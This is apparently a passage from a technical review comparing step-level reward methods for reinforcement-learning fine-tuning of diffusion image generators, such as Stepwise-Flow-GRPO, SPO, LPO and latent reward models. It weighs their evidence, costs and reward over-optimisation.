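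*DenseGRPO* (2026) had already rewarded each denoising step by how much it raised the score of a deterministically completed image. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* calls it the first method to do so systematically. DenseGRPO normalises these gains separately at each step, which gives all steps equal weight. When Savani and colleagues tried per-step normalisation in their own method, training was slower but eventually reached a similar reward.

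### Faster learning, but not clearly a higher ceiling

Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with three reward models on GenEval-style prompts, and with PickScore on a second set of prompts. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO gained more reward per update in all four settings and ended with a higher reward in three.

However, each update takes longer. The table shows the seconds per update on eight A100 GPUs. UnifiedReward, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, ran on eight additional GPUs.

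| Reward model | Generation, Flow-GRPO | Generation, stepwise | Scoring, Flow-GRPO | Scoring, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 13.7 | 24.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| ImageReward | 7.9 | 29.8 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
| UnifiedReward | 56.0 | 136.1 | 48.8 | 114.6 |

The generation times appear to include scoring. Subtracting the scoring time leaves about 21.6 seconds for the stepwise method with all three reward models, and 7.2 seconds for Flow-GRPO with two of them. The stepwise method makes six times as many network calls but takes only about three times as long, because the GPUs can process the substeps from different states in parallel.

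Savani and colleagues report a slowdown of 1.8 to 2.4 times, although their figures for ImageReward give 3.8. They also report that the method needs a third to a half as many updates and converges 20% to 40% faster overall. With ImageReward, any time saved depends on how long it takes to update the weights. The table omits this time, which should be the same for both methods.

The evidence for better images is weaker. After training with PickScore, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO and Flow-GRPO both scored 0.60 on GenEval when the generator ran without classifier-free guidance. With guidance, the stepwise method scored 0.71 and Flow-GRPO 0.68, mainly because the stepwise method was better at counting and positioning.

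In a longer run of 400 GPU hours with GenEval as the reward, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.87. The paper compares this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, a figure it attributes to Liu and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues report a final score of 0.95, so the 0.72 presumably comes from partway through their training. The comparison may show faster learning, but it doesn't show that stepwise credit produces a better final generator.

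In Savani and colleagues' tests, Flow-GRPO training broke down when the reward was UnifiedReward or a mix of text accuracy and PickScore, while the stepwise version kept improving. Liu and colleagues had trained successfully with Flow-GRPO on text accuracy, so the breakdown probably depends on the settings as well as on how the method assigns credit.

Part of the problem may be the noise that Flow-GRPO adds for exploration, which leaves its training images visibly grainy. Savani and colleagues replaced its sampler with one that mixes the predicted image, the predicted noise and fresh noise in proportions that keep the total noise at the right level. With the new sampler, both methods improved substantially, and the stepwise version still learned faster.

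### Where the gains fall

On 256 GenEval prompts, the average size of the gains was largest in the early steps and shrank toward the end. Savani and colleagues conclude that early decisions about composition drive most of the improvement. This fits other evidence that early steps settle content and layout.

But the measurement ignores the sign of each gain, so a rise of 0.1 and a fall of 0.1 count equally. Large early values could therefore also mean that the early scores are unreliable and fluctuate between steps. The same ambiguity affects the paper's example of two runs that end with nearly the same score, in which one run's score dips and recovers and the other's drops sharply later on. These drops may reflect mistakes that later steps corrected, or the score estimates may have been wrong. Finishing many images from each state and averaging their scores would distinguish the two explanations.

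If the early gains are partly noise, normalising all the gains together gives that noise more weight than the smaller, more reliable late gains. The faster learning suggests the early gains contain useful information, but doesn't show how much.

### Predicted and finished images on SD-Turbo

Early scores may be much more reliable for generators that need only a few steps. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this on SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that can make an image in one to four steps. They compared the one-step estimate after a given number of steps with the finished image from a run of that many steps. Each cell below gives the average score over 128 samples, first for the estimates and then for the finished images.

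| Reward model | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | Standard deviation between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 6.08 / 6.08 | 6.05 / 6.02 | 6.01 / 5.89 | 5.92 / 5.81 | 0.36–0.45 |
| ImageReward | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 1.00–1.10 |
| HPSv2 | 27.38 / 27.38 | 27.40 / 27.51 | 27.45 / 27.52 | 27.56 / 27.38 | 0.91–1.41 |
| PickScore | 21.71 / 21.71 | 21.77 / 21.82 | 21.76 / 21.79 | 21.69 / 21.58 | 0.77–0.87 |

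The one-step scores must match because the one-step estimate is the finished image. The other differences are all much smaller than the variation between images, so blur causes little error in the overall level of the scores here.

This is weak evidence about ranking errors, which don't show up in averages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is what matters and argue that smooth reward functions preserve it. But smoothness only limits how much the score can change between similar images, so two images with close scores can still swap ranks. The test also doesn't compare an early estimate with the final image from the same run, which credit assignment requires.

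SD-Turbo is a favourable case for early scoring because it was trained to produce a sharp image in a single network call, whereas an ordinary generator's first estimate is a blurry average. On FLUX, scores taken a fifth of the way through the run still put more than a third of image pairs in the wrong order.

The team's training method, SDPO, scores only the first estimate, the last one and the one least similar to both. It fills in the remaining scores according to how similar each estimate is to these three. Even on SD-Turbo, this led to faster learning than scoring all 50 steps in a test with the aesthetic predictor, measured by both training samples and GPU time. The filled-in scores matched the real ones only loosely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.45. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring each step directly adds noise, which the interpolation smooths out. If they are right,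 the changes in score from one step to the next, which Stepwise-Flow-GRPO uses as its reward, are partly noise.

### An exact score from a deterministic run

*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids early reward estimates. It defines the reward of a noisy state as the expected reward of the final image, so the score of one finished image is a single sample of that expectation. With a deterministic sampler, each noisy state leads to only one image, so that image's score is the exact reward for every state that led to it.

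This is correct, but it gives every state in a run the same reward. The starting noise has already determined the result, so the gain at every step is zero. The exact score shows which noisy states lead to good images, but it can't show which step improved the image.

TDM-R1 instead uses the scores to compare states at the same step from different runs. It trains a second network to tell the promising states from the rest, then uses that network's gradient to train the generator. A four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium improved from 0.61 to 0.92 on GenEval, while the original model scores 0.63 with 80 network calls. Training with deterministic runs was faster and reached a better result than training with random ones, as expected from the earlier argument.

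A sampler can also isolate the effect of a single step by adding noise only there and finishing deterministically, so any difference between the final scores comes from that step. According to Savani and colleagues, TempFlow-GRPO and Granular-GRPO branch their runs this way. Scoring each step by its finished images avoids errors from early scores, but the branches require more network calls. Savani and colleagues found their own method about 1.5 times faster per pass through the data than TempFlow-GRPO.

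### The better image may have had the worse start

Assigning the final result to every step also causes problems when training uses pairs of images instead of groups. D3PO, for example, generates two images from separate runs and assumes that the run with the better image was better at every step. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind Monte Carlo guidance, reject this assumption in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*. They argue that the quality of a noisy state is its expected final reward, which one finished image cannot determine. Noise added later can turn a promising state into a bad image.

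They show pairs of runs whose ranking at an intermediate step conflicts with their final ranking, using both the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. These examples depend on the team's own estimates of the noisy states' quality, so some conflicts may be estimation errors. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes that rankings can change during denoising, which has led several teams to train separate models to judge noisy states.

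Comparing two separate runs can also push training in the wrong direction. Let w mark the better run and l the worse one, and let μ be the centre of the Gaussian from which the next state comes. If the network responds similarly to changes in its weights at both states, the update follows

(x_w − x_l) + (μ_l − μ_w)

where x_w and x_l are the next states. The first part points toward the better run, but the second points back toward the worse one. The team's method, TailorPO, draws both next states from the same current state, so μ_l and μ_w are equal and the second part disappears. It ranks the two by their estimated reward, trains on the result and continues from the better one. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Ren and colleagues report higher rewards than with earlier reinforcement learning and preference methods.

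### Step rewards and over-optimisation

*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with the same first author as the SD-Turbo study, argues that step rewards also reduce over-optimisation. It says a generator that learns only from finished images may overfit to the reward because training ignores the intermediate denoising steps.

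Their method, TDPO-R, trains a small network to predict the final reward from each intermediate image. The reward for a step is the final reward minus this prediction, so a step gets credit when the final reward is higher than predicted, rather than when its own intermediate image scores well. Subtracting the prediction reduces noise without changing the average direction of training, as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the step being judged. Errors in the prediction then do less harm than errors in the early scores of Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

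To measure over-optimisation, the team trained on one reward and checked whether scores on the others fell. TDPO-R achieved a better trade-off between learning speed and scores on the other rewards than existing methods. But it also updates the weights after every denoising step and periodically resets the most active neurons in the prediction network. Zhang and colleagues credit the resets with a significant part of the improvement, so step rewards alone don't explain the result.

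Training on finished images doesn't have to cause severe over-optimisation either. When Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on GenEval without the KL penalty, an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, it fell only to 4.01, and the GenEval score was 0.95 in both cases. The penalty slowed training, though, and occasional reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts.

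## Reward models trained on noisy states (latent reward models)

Ordinary reward models misjudge unfinished images partly because they were trained on finished ones. NARF and NoisyCLIP corrected this problem for the task of choosing among candidates. Other teams have trained reward models for the whole run, with the noise level as an extra input. Most of these models score the noisy latent directly, so they need neither a one-step estimate nor a decoder.

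### Adding noise to a human choice

The training data still comes from people choosing between finished images. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) add the same amount of noise to both images of a pair and assume the better image stays better. They fine-tuned PickScore on noised pairs from Pick-a-Pic and call the result a step-aware preference model. It still scores x̂0, but it has been trained on blurry estimates and takes the noise level as an input.

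Step-by-step preference optimization (SPO) draws four possible next states from the current one, much as TailorPO draws two. It trains the generator to be more likely to produce the highest-scoring state and less likely to produce the lowest-scoring one, then continues from a randomly chosen one of the four.

The untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average PickScore of 20.53. SPO raised this to 21.43, or to 21.19 if the preference model did not receive the noise level. Replacing the preference model with the ordinary PickScore model lowered the average to 20.28, so training on PickScore's scores for unfinished images reduced its scores for the finished ones. Fine-tuning the preference model on noised pairs closed most of the gap between 20.28 and 21.43, even without the noise level.

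SPO trains only at noise levels up to 750, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise. It did not solve the problem at the noisiest steps, and when Liang and colleagues also trained on the levels above 750, the average PickScore dropped to 19.77.

### Using a generator's network to score latents

A diffusion network is a natural candidate for scoring these noisier states. It was trained on latents at every noise level, with the prompt and noise level as inputs, and estimating the noise requires inferring what the image probably contains.

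In *DRM* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested how much this training helps. Their diffusion-based reward model (DRM) starts from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without its last three layers. After one pass through the preference data, it agreed with people on 71.9% of the HPDv3 test pairs. The same network with random starting weights reached 63.0% after three passes.

The Latent Reward Model (LRM), from *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, came earlier and uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 or SDXL. It computes a score as follows:

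1. Run the generator's network on the noisy latent with the prompt, and average the internal features over the picture.
2. Run it again with an empty prompt, and exaggerate the difference between the two sets of middle-layer features: v = v_prompt + 6.5 (v_prompt − v_empty). This is the idea behind classifier-free guidance, and it makes the score depend more on how well the picture fits the prompt.
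3. Project the image features and the prompt's text features to vectors of the same length.
4. Multiply the cosine similarity of the two vectors by a scaling constant.

To train the model, the team encodes both images of a human-labelled pair, adds noise at a random level and applies the usual pairwise loss. This updates the network and the text encoder, but the image encoder stays frozen so that the latents keep their meaning.

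Latent Preference Optimization (LPO) then trains a generator much as SPO does, using LRM to score the candidates. It skips a step if the best and worst candidates score almost the same. The SPO and LPO papers both varied the noise levels at which Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained and measured the average PickScore of the finished images.

| Noise levels trained | SPO | LPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 20.53 | 20.56 |
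| Low and medium (up to 750 for SPO, 700 for LPO) | 21.43 | 21.02 |
| Only the noisiest (750 to 950) | – | 21.54 |
| All (up to 1,000 for SPO, 950 for LPO) | 19.77 | 21.69 |

LPO did worse than SPO at low and medium noise. Its advantage came from the noisiest steps, where SPO's scorer had failed. This is good evidence that LRM's scores contain useful information at those steps, although the methods also differ in which pairs they skip and in the exact noise levels.

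Those steps settle layout and content. LPO also raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's GenEval score from 42.6 to 48.4 out of 100, while SPO lowered it to 40.5. In a study with 200 prompts and five expert evaluators, LPO's images beat SPO's on overall preference, appearance and fit to the prompt.

### Where the 28-fold speed-up comes from

The LRM paper reports that LPO trains 2.5 to 28 times faster than existing methods. The figures below are in A100 GPU hours. Diffusion-DPO trains on stored human choices without a reward model and applies each choice to every step of the run.

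| Method | SD 1.5: reward model | SD 1.5: generator | SDXL: reward model | SDXL: generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 0 | 240 | 0 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 32 | 48 | 116 | 118 |
| LPO | 15 | 8 | 52 | 40 |

The 28-fold speedup is for LPO over Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, so it is weak evidence for the benefit of scoring latents instead of decoded images. SPO is a closer comparison, and LPO was 3.5 times faster than SPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.5 times faster on SDXL. But LPO trained the generator for 5 epochs and SPO for 10, so some of that speedup comes from shorter training. Better scores may have made the shorter training possible.

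### A label that belongs to the finished image

SPO's assumption that noise preserves the preferred order looks doubtful. Suppose people chose an image for its fine detail, although the other image fitted the prompt better. Heavy noise hides the detail but not the layout, so the rejected image may be the more promising of the two when both are noisy. The LRM team found that over 70% of the chosen images in Pick-a-Pic had a lower aesthetic or CLIP score than the rejected image.

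But labels can be useful even if they are wrong for some noisy pairs. In the two-image world, suppose people always prefer +1 to −1, and each training pair contains one of each, with independent noise and α² = σ² = 0.5. Among pairs whose noisy states are 0.354 and −0.354, the first state came from +1 in 88% of cases. The label therefore favours the first state 88% of the time, and a model trained on many such pairs learns this probability. At α² = 0.1, the probability for the same two states is only 62%.

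From clean labels, the model learns how likely each noisy state is to belong to the preferred image. This is close to ranking states by expected final reward, but the average is over images in the dataset, while sampling requires an average over the images its own generator could still make. If the dataset comes from older generators, the two averages can differ even with unlimited data.

The team's own remedy is to keep a pair only if the chosen image matches the prompt at least as well as the rejected one by two automatic measures and its aesthetic score is at most 0.5 lower. This filter keeps 168,539 of the 511,840 pairs that had a clear winner. Without it, LPO's GenEval score was 45.7 instead of 48.4.

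The filter also changes what the model learns to prefer. A stricter version, which required the chosen image to score at least as high as the rejected one on aesthetics, raised the generator's average aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.39 but lowered GenEval to 45.8. So the improvement over unfiltered data may come from labels that are more reliable under noise or from giving prompt-matching more weight, and the experiment does not separate the two.

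Two papers from 2026 change which noisy states are compared. In *Consistent Noisy Latent Rewards for Trajectory Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Xian, He and colleagues note that the ranking of two runs can depend on the step at which they are scored, so they score at several steps and look for inconsistencies before choosing a run to learn from. In *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, Lu, Wang and colleagues note that datasets usually store only the final images. Adding fresh noise to these may not reproduce the states that the generator passed through, so their method takes the original starting noise into account.

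### Less confidence at higher noise (DiNa-LRM)

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, build the loss of information into the training formula. Their model, DiNa-LRM, uses the Thurstone model of choice, in which a person's impression of an image is its true score plus random Gaussian error. The probability of preferring the first image is then

P = Φ((r1 − r2) / √(2 s_t²)), with s_t² = 2σ_t² + 0.01

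Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and r1 and r2 are the model's scores for the two noisy latents. The 0.01 represents human disagreement about finished images. The other term grows with the noise level σ_t, which equals t in a flow-matching model.

Suppose the first latent scores 0.5 higher than the second. At t = 0.1, s_t² = 0.03, so P = Φ(0.5/0.245) = Φ(2.04), or 98%. At t = 0.8, s_t² = 1.29, so P = Φ(0.5/1.606) = Φ(0.31), or 62%. For P to reach 98% at t = 0.8, the score difference would have to be 3.3.

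For each pair, training minimises 1 − √P, where P is the model's predicted probability of the human choice. When P is 2%, the loss is 0.86, compared with 3.9 under the usual logarithmic loss, so a few misleading labels affect training less.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on four sets of human choices and averaged the results. Training only on clean latents gave 64.9%. Training at all noise levels with a fixed uncertainty gave 70.7%, and letting the uncertainty grow with noise raised this to 71.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training at many noise levels. A model trained with the pairwise loss can already learn lower confidence at high noise by moving the scores closer together, as in the toy example, which may be why the explicit formula adds less than a percentage point.

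As a side effect of the formula, the average score difference between the preferred image and the other one grew from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8. Scores can therefore be compared only at the same noise level. A method that rewards each step for the rise in score, such as Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, would have to rescale them first.

### Accuracy and cost on finished images

DiNa-LRM can also score finished images. It first adds noise to the latent, because its accuracy is highest at noise levels between about 0.3 and 0.7 and lower on nearly clean latents. Its average accuracy is 71.5% at t = 0.4, and combining features from three noise levels raises it to 72.5%. HPSv3, which uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, reaches 74.8%, while LRM's SDXL version reaches 61.7%.

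Much of DiNa-LRM's lead over LRM may come from its training data. DiNa-LRM was trained on about 800,000 pairs from HPDv3, and LRM on the much smaller filtered part of Pick-a-Pic. When Liu and colleagues rebuilt DiNa-LRM on SDXL, it scored 74.9% on the HPDv3 test set, against 53.8% for LRM. On ImageReward's test set, it scored 60.9%, against 60.4% for LRM.

In a ReFL update at 1024 × 1024 resolution, DiNa-LRM used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3 and 71% less computation for the reward, largely because it avoids the decoder. With the same number of updates, it also raised PickScore, which was not a training target, faster than HPSv3 did.

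That test still used one-step estimates. It took x̂0 from one of the last ten of 40 steps, added noise up to t = 0.4 and scored the result. The added noise probably hides some of the remaining blur, so this approach may be a useful compromise for late steps. The test doesn't show whether DiNa-LRM can predict a final score from an early state.

### How early a prediction can work

Noise removes information that no reward model can recover. DRM's accuracy on HPDv3 pairs was 74.0% without noise, 73.0% at noise level 500 of 1,000, and 65.1% at level 750. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so DRM lost almost none of its advantage over guessing at level 500, but more than a third of it at level 750.

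*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (Feng, Guan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on these noisier states. The method leaves the generator unchanged and adds 32 registers, extra vectors that collect information from the generator's layers without affecting the image. A small network turns the registers into scores. Its training labels are HPSv3 and ImageReward rankings of finished images for the same prompt.

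The table shows average accuracy on the same four sets of human choices, for finished images and at t = 0.8.

| Reward model | Finished images | Noise level 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.3% | – |
| HPSv3 | 74.8% | – |
| LRM (SDXL) | 61.7% | 58.0% |
| DiNa-LRM | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| Registers, both scores combined | – | 68.3% |

The registers produce a separate score for each of the two reward models. Used alone, the score trained to match ImageReward agreed with people 66.2% of the time on average at t = 0.8, slightly more often than ImageReward itself did on the finished images. The registers cannot have had more information about the pictures than ImageReward had, but they also learned from HPSv3, which agrees with people more often. Learning from the generator's features may also have smoothed out some of ImageReward's mistakes. Agreement with people is therefore a poor measure of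 how well the registers predict ImageReward's final score.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the test adds noise. Feng and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, add identical noise to both images of a training pair. If the test pairs also share their noise, they are easier to rank than candidates with independent noise. In the toy world, shared noise leaves the state from +1 2α above the state from −1, so any score that rises with x ranks every pair correctly at any noise level. With independent noise at α² = 0.1, even the best possible score is right only 68% of the time. Real images are more complicated, but the accuracy at t = 0.8 may still overstate how well the registers could choose among candidates with different starting noise. That accuracy is more relevant to SPO's comparisons, whose candidates share a current state.

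Feng and colleagues also compared the registers' scores directly with the final scores of 800 images. The rank correlation was between 0.76 and 0.83 and barely changed between noise levels 0.2 and 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means that about 80% of pairs are in the right order. But some of that agreement may come from differences between prompts.

In the team's 42-step runs on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the sampler also reaches a noise level of 0.8 only after 18 steps, or 43% of the network calls. In the DOG-Trim test on FLUX, an ordinary reward model's early scores put 76% of same-prompt pairs in the right order after 40% of the steps. The generators and tests differ, but the registers' lead over an ordinary reward model at that stage could be small. The registers have not been tested on ranking same-prompt candidates after 10% or 20% of the steps.

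### Training on these scores

Step-by-step training can use direct scores for noisy states instead of unreliable estimates. DRM's training method, Step-GRPO, draws several next states from the same current state and compares their DRM scores. Ordinary GRPO, which used DRM only on finished images, needed about 3.5 times as many GPU hours to reach the same DRM score. The difference in final results was smaller. The average HPSv3 score, which was not a training target, rose from 8.95 for the untuned model to 10.28 with step scores and 10.07 without them.

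Registers also supply a gradient with respect to the noisy state. Feng and colleagues use it to construct a target for every step:

target = original model's next state + α · (size of that step) · (direction that raises the register score)

The generator is trained to match the target at each state it produces, without passing gradients through a decoder or a sequence of steps. The direction estimates the gradient of expected final reward, whereas ReFL uses the reward's gradient at x̂0. Accurate rankings do not guarantee accurate gradients, as Sahu and colleagues showed with their rippled classifier, so the generated images are better evidence here than the accuracy table.

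All the trained models in the next table used HPSv3, directly or through registers. MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA are separate networks that rate image quality, and a drop in their scores can be a sign of over-optimisation.

| Method | SD3 Medium: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA | FLUX.1-dev: HPSv3 | MUSIQ | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 8.55 | 73.2 | 0.694 | 9.89 | 72.9 | 0.669 |
| ReFL | 10.84 | 67.0 | 0.512 | 12.00 | 56.8 | 0.428 |
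| Flow-GRPO | 10.26 | 74.3 | 0.692 | 12.06 | 75.9 | 0.697 |
| Registers | 11.57 | 74.9 | 0.726 | 12.38 | 74.4 | 0.648 |

The registers gave the highest HPSv3 scores without ReFL's large losses in quality, and matched Flow-GRPO's HPSv3 scores with 14 to 33 times fewer GPU hours. The target formula may explain much of the difference in quality, because it ties every step to what the original model would have done. A fairer comparison would apply the same constraint to ReFL. ReFL's losses also depend on the reward. When ReFL trained SD3 Medium on ImageReward, the model scored 1.68 on that reward, compared with 1.44 for the registers, and both quality measures rose slightly.

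The same direction can steer sampling without any training. On SD3 Medium, it raised the HPSv3 score from 8.55 to 10.70, but sampling took 1.8 times as long. As a control, Feng and colleagues replaced it with the classifier-free guidance direction, scaled by the same rule, and the score was 8.50, close to the original 8.55. The gain therefore comes from what the registers learned. Steering only the first 18 steps kept about 80% of the gain, so the registers are useful at high noise even if their ranking accuracy there is uncertain.

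With longer training, a generator can still exploit a latent reward model. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on DiNa-LRM with a faster version of Flow-GRPO. PickScore rose at first, then levelled off or fell. By step 780, the generator was adding people that the prompts did not mention, and its images were drifting toward an anime style. Penalties for moving away from the original model delayed this. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model that scores latents may miss flaws visible only in the decoded pixels.

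### One reward model per latent space

A network can use latents only from the encoder it works with. Training with LRM's Stable Diffusion 1.5 version raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same encoder, from 48.6 to 56.0. On SDXL, which has a different encoder, it lowered the score from 49.4 to 40.9. NoisyCLIP transfers more easily because it turns latents into images before scoring them.

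Liu and colleagues reply that they offer the training method for general use, not any single trained model. They applied it to SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and Z-Image-Turbo, and average accuracy stayed between 69.9% and 71.6%. A reward model trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also improved the larger model in the same family, which shares its latent space.

Registers are more closely tied to their generator because they use its internal layers. Feng and colleagues trained a separate set for FLUX.1-dev, which averaged 70.0% at t = 0.8. Training LRM took only 15 to 52 A100 hours, so it is practical for a developer to retrain it for each new encoder. People who can use a commercial generator only through a web service can't access its latents, so they still need a reward model that scores pictures.
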